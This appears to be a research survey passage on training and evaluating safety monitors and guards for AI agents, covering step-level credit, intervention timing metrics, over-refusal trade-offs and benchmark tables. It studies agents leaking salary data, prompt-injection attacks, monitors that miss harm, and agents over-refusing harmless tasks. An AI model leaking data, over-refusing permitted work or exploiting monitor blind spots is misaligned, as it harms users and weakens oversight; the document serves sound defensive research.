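The 81 refusals provide most of the protection. Replacing the hazard demonstrations with more refusals lowered completed work by 6.5 points compared with the full mixture and barely improved safety. The safety test also favours refusal, because an attack counts as avoided even if the agent failed by accident or refused a request it could have carried out safely.

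A single score can also hide when an agent turned back. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) therefore samples four attempts at each task and has a judge compare complete episodes in pairs, choosing the safer, more appropriate one. An attempt gets 1 point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie.

Suppose the office agent makes four attempts. In one it sends the summary to finance staff, in another it exports the whole workbook but stops before the email, and in the other two it leaks the salaries. The scores would be 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. A check for leaks alone would give the first two attempts the same score. The judge can also score an early refusal higher than a late one, but all steps in an attempt still get the same score.

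Agarwal and colleagues tested the change by training Qwen2.5-7B both ways. With one score per episode, the model refused 79% of harmful tasks, and attacks hidden in the user's prompt succeeded 51% of the time. With pairwise comparisons, it refused 87%, and the attacks succeeded 42% of the time. The complete method, which also teaches the agent to write out a safety check, raised refusals of harmless tasks from 13% to 23% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and lowered them from 43% to 19% for Phi-4. Phi-4 also became somewhat easier to attack.

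*RUBAS* (2026) gives a complete episode four separate scores, for the choice of tools, their arguments, the response and helpfulness. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) discourages needless caution more directly, by rewarding the agent on a harmless request only if it calls the tool without first asking for confirmation. On a sensitive request, the agent must ask for confirmation and then follow the answer.

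### Comparing the two kinds of credit

No one appears to have directly tested the choice in the salary table by training the same agent on the same unsafe episodes, once with whole-episode penalties and once with penalties on chosen steps. The nearest experiments give mixed results.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) trained a medical model to question a simulated patient and then decide what to do. When only the final decision earned a reward, the agent often learned to decide too soon, sometimes after one question. Its average reward rose, but its performance on high-risk diagnostic cases collapsed in some training runs. Giving extra credit for questions that reduced uncertainty improved results on new diagnostic cases and prevented the collapse in all three runs.

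This supports step credit, but the test set contained only two high-risk cases, and the credit rewarded useful steps instead of punishing unsafe ones. In a separate task about adjusting a drug dose, the agent asked too few questions when it got too little credit and too many when it got too much.

Penalizing steps can also make an agent worse. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) cites ToRL, an earlier system that learned to use a code interpreter and did worse when training penalized intermediate code runs. Failed attempts may often be useful steps towards working code.

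Gu and colleagues came closest to a direct test, but they were training StepSafe, a monitor that decides whether an agent may take its next action. They trained the same small model with several kinds of credit:

| How the monitor earned credit | Unsafe episodes not stopped in time | Safe episodes left alone |
|---|---|---|
| One score for all its decisions in an episode | 31.5% | 73.4% |
| A score for each decision, compared across the whole task | 34.8% | 74.3% |
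| A score for each decision, compared with other answers at the same point | 26.4% | 70.1% |

Scoring each decision was not enough to beat whole-episode credit. Gu and colleagues explain that most steps are routine, so easy decisions to continue dominate training in the second method. The third method compares only answers to the same question, "may the agent do this now?", and gives safe and unsafe steps equal weight. It missed the least harm but also interrupted safe episodes most often, so part of its advantage comes from intervening more.

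### Missed harm and needless blocking

Any monitor can let less harm through by blocking more actions, including safe ones. *StepGuard* tries to control that trade-off in a guard that checks tool calls before they run. The guard's training data come from a program that writes an unsafe episode around one chosen step, keeps everything before that step and generates two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the risky action. In the other, it notices the risk and finishes the task another way.

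For the salary leak, all three versions could share steps 1 to 3. The agent would then pick the list with contractors in one version, refuse to send the workbook in another, and pick the finance staff list in the third. Since the openings are identical, the guard has to judge the action that follows. Another episode uses the same tools for harmless work, so the guard doesn't learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous.

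After learning from about 3,000 such examples, the guard judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The researchers then used a version of GRPO that gives more weight to whichever kind the guard is currently getting wrong more often. If D is its accuracy on safe examples minus its accuracy on unsafe ones, adjusted for a target gap, the weights are

safe: 1 + λ max(−D, 0)

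unsafe: 1 + λ max(D, 0)

The next table compares ordinary and balanced training. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are tests in which the guard protects a working agent from planted instructions.

| | Ordinary GRPO | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Safe cases judged correctly | 75.3% | 78.4% |
| Unsafe cases judged correctly | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | 0.9% | 1.2% |
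| AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | 9.0% | 9.3% |

Balancing reduced the accuracy gap from 13 points to 8, and the protected agents completed more work with a very small increase in successful attacks. The guard performed worse on AgentHarm, where users make harmful requests themselves. It cut the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

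### Labels that use only what was visible

A live monitor has to act before the episode ends, so its training labels should not depend on the outcome. Suppose an annotator who knows about the leak marks the export at step 3 as the place to stop. The agent exports the whole workbook in 60 tries, which all look the same at step 3, but only 30 of them go on to leak. A monitor trained on this label would stop all 60, including the 30 that would not have leaked.

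At step 4 the monitor can see the chosen list. If the record shows who is on it, the monitor can stop only the 30 tries that would leak. If the record shows only the name "Finance team", the monitor can't tell which tries would leak, and the best response is to ask who the members are.

Gu and colleagues build both responses into their labels. For each unsafe episode they record three landmarks:

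- **Signal:** the first step at which the risk is visible in the record so far.
- **Boundary:** the step that would break the rule if it ran.
- **Last preventable step:** the latest step at which intervening still prevents the harm.

Before each action, the monitor must output "continue", "ask" or "stop". The landmarks determine how training scores each output. The last column applies this scheme to the salary leak, for a company that forbids preparing an email to outsiders that contains salary data.

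| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop | Salary leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | +1 | −1 | −1 | Steps 1 and 2 |
| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | Step 3 |
| At the boundary, if harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 | Step 4 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | None |
| Last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 | Step 5 |

Step 6 comes after the harm and isn't used in training. The advantage of each answer the monitor gives is that answer's score minus the average score of the other answers sampled at the same point. Later events don't affect the advantage, so a correct "continue" at step 1 keeps its credit even if the monitor misses the email at step 5.

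Some hindsight can still get into the labels. In a safe episode, the correct answer is "continue" at every step. If the signal in the salary leak is at step 3, training rewards the monitor for asking there but penalizes it for asking after the same opening in an episode that ended safely. With equal numbers of the two episodes, "continue" and "ask" each earn an average reward of 0, so training favors neither. Placing the signal at step 4, when the recipients appear, would remove the conflict.

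The accuracy of the landmarks is also uncertain, because a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the labels. Gu and colleagues checked the last preventable steps by comparing two scores for each monitor, one that counts every intervention and one that counts only those made in time. The scores correlate at 0.982, but this is weak evidence that the labels mark the exact steps. The scores differ only in whether they count late interventions, so they would probably correlate strongly even if many labels were a few steps off.

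The finished monitors did well against others with open weights. The next table covers 4,033 episodes from five benchmarks.

| Monitor | Unsafe episodes not stopped in time | Safe episodes left alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
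| TS-Guard | 39.4% | 75.8% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |

ShieldAgent missed very little because it flagged almost two-thirds of the safe episodes. In a separate analysis of timing, the smaller StepSafe model first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe episodes and one action earlier in 29.4%. It intervened two or more actions too early in 19.5%, and too late or never in 21.3%.

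### Measuring whether an alarm came in time

Felicia and colleagues designed StepShield to measure timing separately from detection. If the agent departs from its task at step r and the monitor first raises an alarm at step d, the early-intervention rate is

EIR = (flagged unsafe episodes with r ≤ d ≤ r + 3) / (all flagged unsafe episodes)

Several monitors were tested on 108 unsafe episodes and 108 safe ones with matching tasks. One monitor used 847 fixed text patterns, such as commands often found in attacks. Another used GPT-4.1-mini to judge each step in context.

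| Monitor | Unsafe episodes flagged | Safe episodes flagged | EIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 |

Flagging every episode at a random step would give an EIR of 0.24, so the rules' timing was no better than chance. On average, they flagged an episode five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Their 86% detection rate is mostly the result of matching ordinary code, as their many false alarms on safe episodes show. Multiplying the detection rate by EIR gives the share of all unsafe episodes flagged within the window, about 20% for the rules and 85% for GPT-4.1-mini.

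The window suits these coding episodes better than it would the salary leak. If the agent in the leak departs from its task at step 4, an alarm at step 6 counts as early, although the agent sent the email at step 5. An alarm at step 3 gets no credit, even if it leads someone to check the recipients. StepSafe's last preventable step works better for the leak, if someone can locate that step correctly.

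A guard that judges single actions well may not prevent much harm either. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested guards on 324 actions proposed by computer-use agents, and the best guard classified 79.9% of them correctly. Without a guard, an agent completed 37.8% of full tasks unsafely. With the best guard, this fell only to 33.3%, and the share completed safely stayed at 62.2%.

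### Explaining a failure and preventing it

In the live part of ReplayRCA, by Canale and Soulis, a supervisor model monitors an agent in the simulated online shop. The supervisor either allows or replaces each refund, cancellation, email or stock adjustment before the agent carries it out, and does the same when the agent is about to declare the task finished. It can intervene only once and isn't told whether the run will fail. The test mixed the 62 failed runs from the diagnosis test with 25 successful ones.

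Four models took both tests. The table gives the gain over placebo replays in each test, in percentage points.

| Model | Explaining afterwards | Intervening live | False alarms in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at explaining failures but the weakest at live supervision. It scored 14.5 points lower on the live test, with a 95% interval of 5 to 23 points. The other three models that took both tests showed no statistically significant difference between their two scores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took only the live test and scored +43.5, which was also higher than Sol's score.

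Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, so it would have scored perfectly on them if only detection were measured. But it had trouble choosing when to intervene and what to do. It made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, in 81% of those runs, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. In 40% of the runs where it both chose a step to intervene at and later named a step to blame, it intervened before the step it blamed.

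An agent told early on to read something still makes the later decision itself, and can make the same mistake. In the salary leak, a supervisor that used its one intervention at step 2 to make the agent read the data policy could not block the email at step 5.

The smaller choice of steps in the live test doesn't seem to explain the gap, since a live supervisor could have acted at the blamed step in 90% of Sol's valid explanations. Testing explanations restricted to those steps would settle the point, but Canale and Soulis have not yet done this.
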